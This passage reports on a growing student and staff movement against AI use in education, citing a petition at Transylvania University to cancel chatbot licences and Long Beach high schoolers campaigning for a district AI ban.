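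In March, about a third of the students at Transylvania University, a Kentucky school with fewer than 1,000 students, signed a petition to cancel its ChatGPT and Gemini licences, for which it had paid $120,000. El Espectador's *El movimiento contra la IA en las universidades está creciendo* reports that some students told the organisers they used AI and were ashamed of it. They were willing to oppose a product they still used, much like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok.

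Some students and staff refuse to use AI at all. El Espectador describes a growing number of conscientious objectors, including a researcher at the University of Kentucky who obtained a religious exemption. Campaigners in several countries also want students to be able to refuse assignments that require chatbots without losing marks. If universities agreed, refusal would become much easier for people who already want to abstain. In Long Beach, California, about ten high school students were campaigning for their district to ban AI in schools. One had relied on AI in a history course, got an A and then failed the external exam, according to Long Beach Post's *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom*. She decided to study without AI, more for the sake of her own education than because of any company's safety decisions.
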